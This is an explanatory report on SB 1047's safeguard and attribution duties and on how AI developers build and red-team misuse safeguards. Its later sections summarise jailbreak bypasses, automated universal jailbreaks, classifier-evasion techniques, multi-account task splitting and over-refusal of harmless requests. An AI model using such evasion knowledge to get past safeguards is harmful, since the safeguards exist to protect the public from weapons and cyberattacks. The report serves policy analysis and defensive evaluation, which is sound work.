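# What "reasonable safeguards" could mean for dangerous AI capabilities, and how AI actions are attributed to models and users

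## What does it mean to require "reasonable safeguards" for a dangerous AI model?

A "reasonable safeguards" requirement legally obliges a company that trains a powerful AI model to take precautions, before releasing it, against someone using it to cause a catastrophe. The phrase comes from Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so no court ever interpreted it. Its drafts are still useful because they show legislators trying to write two demands into law and changing their approach as they revised the bill.

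The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced, set two requirements for a developer that could not rule out a dangerous ability in its model. Before release, the developer had to implement "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to prevent an individual from using that ability to cause mass deaths or comparable damage. The developer also had to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that the model's actions and any resulting harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model and to any user responsible. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 analysis, published under the same title, describes the same two duties in the amended version of March 20.

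### Models, access and actors

A model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves.

Developers give people access to a model in two ways. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Every request then passes through machines the company controls, so the company can refuse the request, record it or close the account. Or the company can make the model "open-weight" by publishing the weights for anyone to download. People then run and modify copies on their own hardware, and the developer doesn't see what they do. SB 1047 covered both kinds of access, which caused several of its drafting problems.

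The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service, and the user gives it tasks. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when it runs a chatbot on a model it trained. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take actions as well as produce text. Attribution is more pressing for agents because their actions can affect people who never see the instructions behind them.

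The bill placed almost all of its duties on the developer, which the February text defined as a person who creates, owns or otherwise has responsibility for a model. The definition excluded end users and firms building applications on someone else's model. The bill covered deployers only indirectly, by requiring the original developer to impose "reasonable requirements" on anyone who developed a "derivative model." That term included any copy of a model, modified or not, and any combination of a model with other software.

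### Which models, and which harms

The early text applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or expected to perform about as well as a model of that size. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest existing models had probably used about 10^25. He argued that tests had found warning signs in those models but no hazardous capabilities, so testing became prudent for a model ten times larger. A model could cross the threshold without being dangerous, and a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", which meant finding that the developer could reasonably rule out that the model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability.

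A hazardous capability meant that someone could use the model to enable one of the following harms, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone builds or uses;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more in damage;
- damage on the same scale from a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
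- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

"Critical harm" referred to the same list. The definition also covered abilities that appear only after outside experts fine-tune the model to bring them out.

Much depends on the phrase "significantly more difficult", which refers to what researchers call uplift, or how much the model raises a person's chance of causing the harm compared with the other tools available. A model that only repeats information found in any library gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Even the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, criticized the dollar figure, telling the committee that a $500 million threshold would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing.

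### Three limits in one word

A separate restriction prohibited a developer from releasing the model, even with safeguards in place, if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that an individual could use its hazardous capabilities, or those of a derivative, to cause a critical harm.

The word "reasonable" sets a different limit in each of three phrases. "Reasonable safeguards" limits the effort required of the developer, who need not take every conceivable precaution. "Unreasonable risk" limits the risk that may remain once the safeguards are in place. "To the extent reasonably possible" limits how much traceability the law can require.

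A developer can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose it takes every precaution known to the industry, but testers still get serious help with a pathogen from the model. The developer's effort may have been reasonable, but the remaining risk may still be unreasonable, in which case it can't release the model. Or suppose a company vets its customers so strictly that misuse is very unlikely, but keeps no usable records. It could pass the risk test and still breach the attribution duty.

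The ambiguity is harder to resolve for open-weight models. A developer that has published its weights can truthfully say that it can't reasonably trace what strangers do with their copies. The text did not settle whether this excuses the developer, or whether the developer should be judged on whether it was reasonable to choose a form of release that makes tracing impossible.

The February version gave "reasonable" a specific test in one place. A positive safety determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, and a risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute or certain other expert bodies had identified it by the time of release. A regulator could check that against published findings. But the test applied only to the determination, not to whether the safeguards were good enough.

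### From the March text to the enrolled bill

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The last is the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor. The main clauses compare as follows.

| | Early text (February and March 2024) | Enrolled text (September 2024) |
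|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or comparable performance | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| Who owes safeguards | Developers of covered models without a positive safety determination | Developers of all covered models |
| Harm | A hazardous capability to enable listed harms, significantly harder to cause without the model | A critical harm that the model causes or "materially" enables |
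| Safeguards | Reasonable safeguards to prevent an individual from using hazardous capabilities | Reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against the model or its derivatives causing or materially enabling critical harm |
| Attribution | To the model and any user responsible, as far as reasonably possible | To the model and its derivatives, with reasonable care and as far as reasonably possible |
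| Release | Refrain while an unreasonable risk of misuse remains | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm; also covers the developer's own use beyond training and evaluation |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, 30% for repeat violations | Up to 10% or 30% of computing cost, only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, shows that the committee's amendments struck the words "any user responsible" from the attribution clause. The committee explained many of its changes at length but gave no reason for this one. It may have been a by-product of redrafting. The early text covered what an individual could do with a model, while the June text covered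 what a model could cause or enable and dropped the individual from the safeguards, attribution and release clauses. A developer could have met the final attribution clause by showing that its model had carried out an attack, without knowing on whose behalf.

California's enrolled bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and contact information of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep those records for seven years. It would not have required identity checks on people using such models.

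The same committee removed the term "hazardous capability", which it thought needlessly duplicated "critical harm". It also considered the "significantly more difficult" test too generous to developers. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, where the bill might not apply because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee replaced the general comparison with a narrower exemption for harms from publicly available information. The enrolled version limited this exemption to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

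The Assembly committee also abolished the positive safety determination, which the bill called a "limited duty exemption" by June. The committee called it confusing, and without it every covered model needed an assessment and safeguards. The California Chamber of Commerce had described the determination as a catch-22, since a developer had to judge a model before training it and could not test a model that did not exist. The Senate committee had answered that developers only had to determine *whether* they could make the finding.

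In the release provision, the committee noticed that "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try its best, so it wrote a flat prohibition instead. Later drafting partly weakened the ban. The June version applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, while the enrolled version required an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one.

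In June the bill still required "reasonable safeguards", along with a written safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. It specified that such assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that Wiener made the change because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in negligence law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that "reasonable assurance" had probably demanded more of developers but had less precedent, so the change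 likely reduced safety rigour and increased legal certainty.

That seems right, and the wording of the safeguards clause supports it. In the enrolled text, "reasonable" describes the developer's conduct in putting safeguards in place, whereas it had previously described the safeguards themselves. A developer whose safeguards failed could more easily defend itself by showing that it had chosen them carefully, although "appropriate" still left a court some room to examine the safeguards.

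The enrolled bill gave courts four considerations that were relevant to reasonable care but not conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The February text had already included close versions of these as factors for model jury instructions.

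Brookings considered a different amendment the most significant. Requested by Anthropic, a leading AI developer, it stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent practices before a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The enrolled text is somewhat less restrictive than this suggests, because it ties civil penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat but lists injunctions separately without that condition. Calvin's overview describes the bar for an injunction as high but reachable, because California law already requires a threat of irreparable injury.

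Responsibility for modified copies remained the weakest part. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model above the compute and cost thresholds became its developer. Below them, the original developer was meant to stay responsible, but the Assembly committee doubted that this was possible. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. The Brookings commentary noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might therefore find that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions showed a lack of reasonable care. The enrolled definition of a derivative made the problem worse through what looks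 like a drafting slip. Read literally, it included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the tuning had cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap tuning that matters most here.

### The complaint about vagueness, and the veto

The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its April analysis that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but that the term appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that interpretation became a concern. It wanted concrete benchmarks that would give developers clear direction and let prosecutors hold them to it. Industry groups raised a similar concern about the duty to follow "industry best practices" and other outside guidance, and proposed waiting until the US AI Safety Institute had finished its work.

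Wiener replied that the open-ended definition of that guidance was intentional. He said it was not yet possible to specify all the appropriate guidelines, or even the organisations that would write them, because the field would keep adapting. He also promised to keep looking for the right balance in response to the wider complaint about reasonableness. "Reasonable" and its variants occur four times in the February version's subdivision on release and eight times in the matching subdivisions of the enrolled bill. To give the word a more definite meaning, the later text added the four considerations, published safety protocols and, from 2026, annual independent audits.

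Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

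Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He did not criticize the reasonable care standard or the attribution duty. The following year, Wiener introduced SB 53, which his office described as a transparency measure requiring the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols.

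## Which safeguards keep a user from exploiting a dangerous capability?

SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines can build some safeguards into the model during training and run others alongside it as requests come in. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that its members usually combine safeguards in layers because each type has known weaknesses.

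A user with an ordinary account might ask a model to write a working attack on the software that controls a city's water supply. The user may be a novice who couldn't write one alone, or an expert who wants to work faster and will keep trying after a refusal. A group may instead divide the job among many accounts so that no single request reveals the plan, and a safeguard that stops the novice may barely slow such a group.

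### What the model knows and what it will do

Developers can start by filtering the training data. They use keyword lists and classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, to remove documents such as weapon instructions or detailed attack methods. A model that never learned how to attack a water system can give little help to a user who wants to attack one. Filtering also adds no delay when a user sends a request, because it happens before release.

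The drawbacks of filtering fall mostly on legitimate users. According to the Frontier Model Forum, removing everything with a possible harmful use would severely degrade a model's value in science, medicine and security. Research on pathogens is useful for vaccines as well as weapons, and defenders need to know how attacks work. A model may also work out a dangerous method by combining harmless material. Filtering can't remove knowledge that users supply in their own requests, so it hinders novices much more than experts.

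Unlearning has the same aim but comes after the main training. The developer trains the model further to overwrite specific knowledge while trying to preserve the rest, which is more precise than retraining from scratch. The Forum still treats unlearning as exploratory. Further training on a small dataset may restore what the developer removed, and the model may infer it again from related knowledge. For now, developers rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment.

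If the model does know how to write the attack, the developer can train it to refuse. One method is to fine-tune it on examples of good refusals. Another is to reward answers preferred by human raters or by a second AI system applying written principles. Refusal training adds almost no computation when a request arrives, but it makes the model sometimes refuse harmless requests. It works best against a novice who asks openly. The Forum warns that it changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, so an unusually framed request, known as a jailbreak, may still bring that capability out.

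A model also can't verify that the person asking about the water system is an engineer with permission to test it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of the company's models. OpenAI has tried using information about the account. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, explains that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use work, meaning work that could serve either harmful or legitimate ends, for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

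### Classifiers on the conversation

The next layer is a set of classifiers, separate from the model, that screen the user's input and the model's output. They can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. Anthropic uses them on Claude Fable, the version of its most capable model that it offers to the general public.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs the check in two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anything the probe flags as cyber-related goes to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This reduces the computation needed, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed and the larger classifier runs only on flagged traffic. Anthropic weighted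 the training data towards long tasks by AI agents, since it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

The company also has to decide what to block. In mid-2026 Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
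| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), turning software flaws into working attacks | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

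The request to attack the water system belongs in the first category. A request to assess the security of the same control software belongs in the second, because Anthropic can't tell whether it is legitimate or harmful without knowing who is asking and under what authority.

Anthropic blocks some of the third and fourth categories to maintain what it calls a "safety margin". It sets the classifiers to trigger even on requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through and a user with a minor jailbreak gets answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic used a larger margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

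When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biology users were affected much more, because the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. People could then ask about lab results or study biology with far fewer interruptions, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

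The cyber classifiers also became less intrusive. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, estimates that they intervene about 60% less often per session for users of its coding tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let the public model look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. Anthropic still blocked the same search in compiled programs, a technique more typical of attackers. A fall in blocked requests can therefore mean that a classifier has become more accurate, that the company permits more, or both.

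When a safeguard blocks a request on most of Anthropic's products, a less capable model takes over, so the user often still gets an answer. For Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* specifies Opus 4.8 for flagged cyber queries and Opus 5 for flagged biology queries. Customers who connect their own software must set up the switch themselves. Falling back to another model makes false alarms less disruptive, so a wide safety margin is easier to justify, but it protects the public only if the weaker model is safe enough to handle the request.

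Classifiers are the most effective safeguard against a persistent expert, although Anthropic thinks preventing every broad jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Repeated attempts give the company time and evidence to do this, provided it keeps records of them.

### Watching accounts, closing them and repairing failures

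A classifier that examines one conversation can miss a plan that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. The developer has to store requests to look for patterns across them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default stored all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests. It deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases and logs each time an employee opens it.

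Business customers give up some confidentiality under this policy. Anthropic has developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer carries out any human review. This should work well when an employee misuses the model or someone steals an employee's account, but less well when the customer itself is misusing it. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without any data retention, so Anthropic lacks the records of their use that this layer depends on.

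OpenAI checks all of Astra's external tool use for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions, and it says this takes significant compute. Unlike the user-risk flags described earlier, which target misuse, this monitoring targets the model's own misbehaviour.

Once a developer has identified a misuser, it can close their account. A ban doesn't affect other customers unless the developer bans the wrong person. It can stop a novice or a lone expert who has only one way in, but a group can carry on with its remaining accounts. Anthropic has faced this problem with distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Anthropic, distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. Its classifiers send suspected distillation traffic to a weaker model, and with Fable 5.1 it stopped offering new developer accounts a feature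 that distillers had exploited. Anthropic can take both measures without knowing who is behind an account, but to stop the whole group it has to link the accounts to one another or to a real person, which a later section covers.

The last layer is repair after a safeguard fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Within about two and a half weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls.

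The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the repair inconvenienced programmers to fix a minor failure.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with industry partners to decide which failures need urgent repair. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The first measure is the same idea as uplift. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner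 detects the flaw.

Fixing a jailbreak can stop novices from copying the method, though it can't undo what the first expert did with it. The fix also has to work in later models, so OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks it found earlier.

### One model, two levels of access

Tiered access is meant to address the problem in the second row of the table, where the same request may come from a defender or an attacker. The developer vets people and organisations in advance and relaxes some safeguards for those it approves.

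Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program for security teams or the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Approval doesn't remove every restriction. For the previous version, the life sciences programme adjusted the biology safeguards for professional research and left all the others in place.

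Mythos and Fable perform almost identically on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The gap is deliberately large on restricted work. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically on cyber tasks to Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over.

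Tiering reduces the burden on legitimate specialists, but they have to apply and wait, and some can't get in at all. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government. Tiering also makes safety depend more on vetting and the security of approved accounts, because someone who passes as a defender or steals a defender's login faces fewer safeguards than an ordinary user.

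Anthropic can also limit what people can do with a model rather than who can use it. Its Claude Security product runs on Mythos but only scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a human to review. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use the product without direct access to Mythos.

OpenAI similarly gives trusted users more access than the public. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for trusted cybersecurity users, which began in February 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and that it warned that legitimate work could trigger the safeguards. At launch, the public version could do defensive tasks such as reviewing code but could not create exploits, which are working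 attacks on software flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Members of a trusted-user programme called Daybreak were to get more access later. Anthropic and OpenAI thus set roughly the same limits on public use. They differ more in how they handle requests beyond those limits, since Anthropic emphasises switching to a weaker model and OpenAI emphasises training Astra itself to refuse.

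Google's safeguards are harder to assess. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, found that Google DeepMind used classifiers but had published almost nothing about how they worked or how robust they were. That finding was about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is much older than Google's current Gemini 4 models, so it is weak evidence about Google's safeguards in late 2026. Google is working with Anthropic and others on the jailbreak severity scale.

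### How company frameworks trigger safeguards

Developers write safety frameworks that specify when these layers must apply. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step process. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning that it could enable severe harm. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

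Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each for a different kind of misuser. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

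Anthropic reports that it's difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed CB-1, so it treats the model as if it had. It runs real-time classifiers, controls who can be exempted from them, rewards outsiders who report failures, gathers threat intelligence, responds rapidly to jailbreaks and protects the model's weights from theft. It judges that these measures make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

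The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted access to dual-use biology research, which goes beyond what CB-1 requires. For cybersecurity, it put the model in the lower of two risk tiers but also added safeguards because the model was approaching the higher one.

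OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the capability levels High and Critical. OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached High. Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI responded to Astra with stronger protections against misuse and stricter isolation and monitoring inside the company.

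OpenAI released a model at its top cyber level in the same week that Anthropic released one in its lower tier, and both companies blocked the public from using them to create exploits. The models and the tests differed, so both ratings could be right. But a regulator couldn't tell from the ratings alone which model was more dangerous or which safeguards were adequate.

The thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model hadn't crossed CB-2, but he called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what test result would have led to a different answer. Companies can change the thresholds too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

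### When a developer can't rule out the capability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards keep people from using them. According to the AI Lab Watch post, the leading companies moved from the first argument to the second in the middle of 2025. Between May and August of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

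A jailbreak poses little danger if the model can't help with a weapon, but if it can, classifiers and other safeguards may be all that keeps the user from getting real assistance. Early drafts of SB 1047 offered an exemption to developers who could rule out a hazardous capability. By late 2025, none of these four companies could have comfortably claimed that exemption for biology.

The new argument also has to cover theft, because safeguards that run on the developer's machines no longer apply if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. For this reason, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* treats misuse through a company's own service as a relatively small problem. It argues that developers largely know how to prevent such misuse, and that people intent on it already have other options with weaker safeguards. It considers theft of the weights and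 models acting on their own to be larger dangers, and says companies were less prepared for them.

In the 2025 versions of their frameworks that the post quotes, Anthropic and OpenAI each reserved the right to lower their own requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection, although OpenAI promised to remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

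## How well do these safeguards work, and how can that be measured before release?

When a company accepts that its model could help someone make a weapon, the case for releasing it depends on how hard its safeguards are to get past. Developers test this mainly by red teaming, which means having people attack the safeguards and recording how often and how quickly they succeed. Developers also measure how much computation the safeguards add and how many harmless requests they refuse, because a system that refused nearly everything would pass any attack test but be useless.

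Red teams mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most of the harmful questions in a field. Someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one helps much less.

### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the basis for the classifiers that now protect Claude Fable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as the model produced it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what to permit and block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to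 computing costs, which made it hard to deploy.

Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, compared a system of the older design with three newer ones. Participants in a bounty programme tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and language models graded the answers. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

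| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, behind a cheaper first classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
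| Production system, with a probe as the first check | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No tester got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The saving in computing is the clearest result. A developer would struggle to argue that protection that needs so little computing is too expensive to provide. The drop in refusals is less impressive than a comparison with the original system suggests. The production system refused 0.05% of traffic and the original system refused 0.38%, but the team's own version of the older design already refused only 0.073%.

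The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the production system were no better than the older design, testers would have expected to find about four vulnerabilities in that many attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Combining the three newer systems gives better evidence that the newer approach helps: testers found eight vulnerabilities in about a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This comparison is still rough because the team changed the bounty payments and the questions between rounds.

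Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Techniques for getting past a classifier can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion techniques on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one technique and to 32% with the other. They were not very reassured by this, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

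The team also replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, and the best probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful ones. Replaying old attacks is a quick way to compare designs. But a live attacker can change tactics when a classifier blocks an attempt, so this figure doesn't predict how often a determined person would succeed.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards with leading developers. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model. On the second, the expert had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

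It had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards, so its experts had avoided most of the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

Progress was also uneven. Some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and even well-defended models were often much easier to break outside biology. AISI sometimes got an answer to a malicious request without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI concluded that the amount of work the developer had put into its defences mattered most. This is relevant to a law that asks whether a developer took reasonable precautions, because it means weak safeguards usually reflect a company's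 choices more than the limits of the technology.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard become a less reliable measure of its strength once a program can do much of the work. If attackers build something similar, they may need mostly computing time to break a safeguard that once took an expert a full day.

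Tests of newer models have concentrated on cybersecurity. Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic hired outside firms to attack its safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end with an exploit, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.
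- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It got useful answers to two, both of them dual-use.

These are good results for the public model, which Anthropic replaced with Fable 5.2 in November, but they are stronger evidence against a universal jailbreak that is easy to find than against one that is hard to find. The single vulnerability in the production classifier took 30 hours to find, in a programme with more than 20 times as many testing hours as Trajectory Labs spent.

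Anthropic also tested the underlying model without its classifiers, which gives some idea of how much refusal training achieves alone. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5, an earlier and less capable model. This slight decline fits AISI's finding. The model also scored slightly below Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs, though the grading was deliberately strict. Its rate of harmless responses rose to 99.5% with the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it in the consumer app.

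Safeguards can test well before launch and still have gaps. Anthropic had red-teamed Fable 5's cyber safeguards internally and externally before the June launch, but Amazon's researchers still found the bypass that led to the export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the bypass got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit.

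### From hours of effort to expected harm

None of these figures shows whether a safeguard is good enough. Seven hours of work might put off someone who is curious but not someone prepared to spend a year on an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use such figures to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example is an argument that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

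The argument covers one kind of attacker and one route to harm at a time. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards a large-scale harm. The developer must separately show that the assistant couldn't raise the risk above the limit in any other way.

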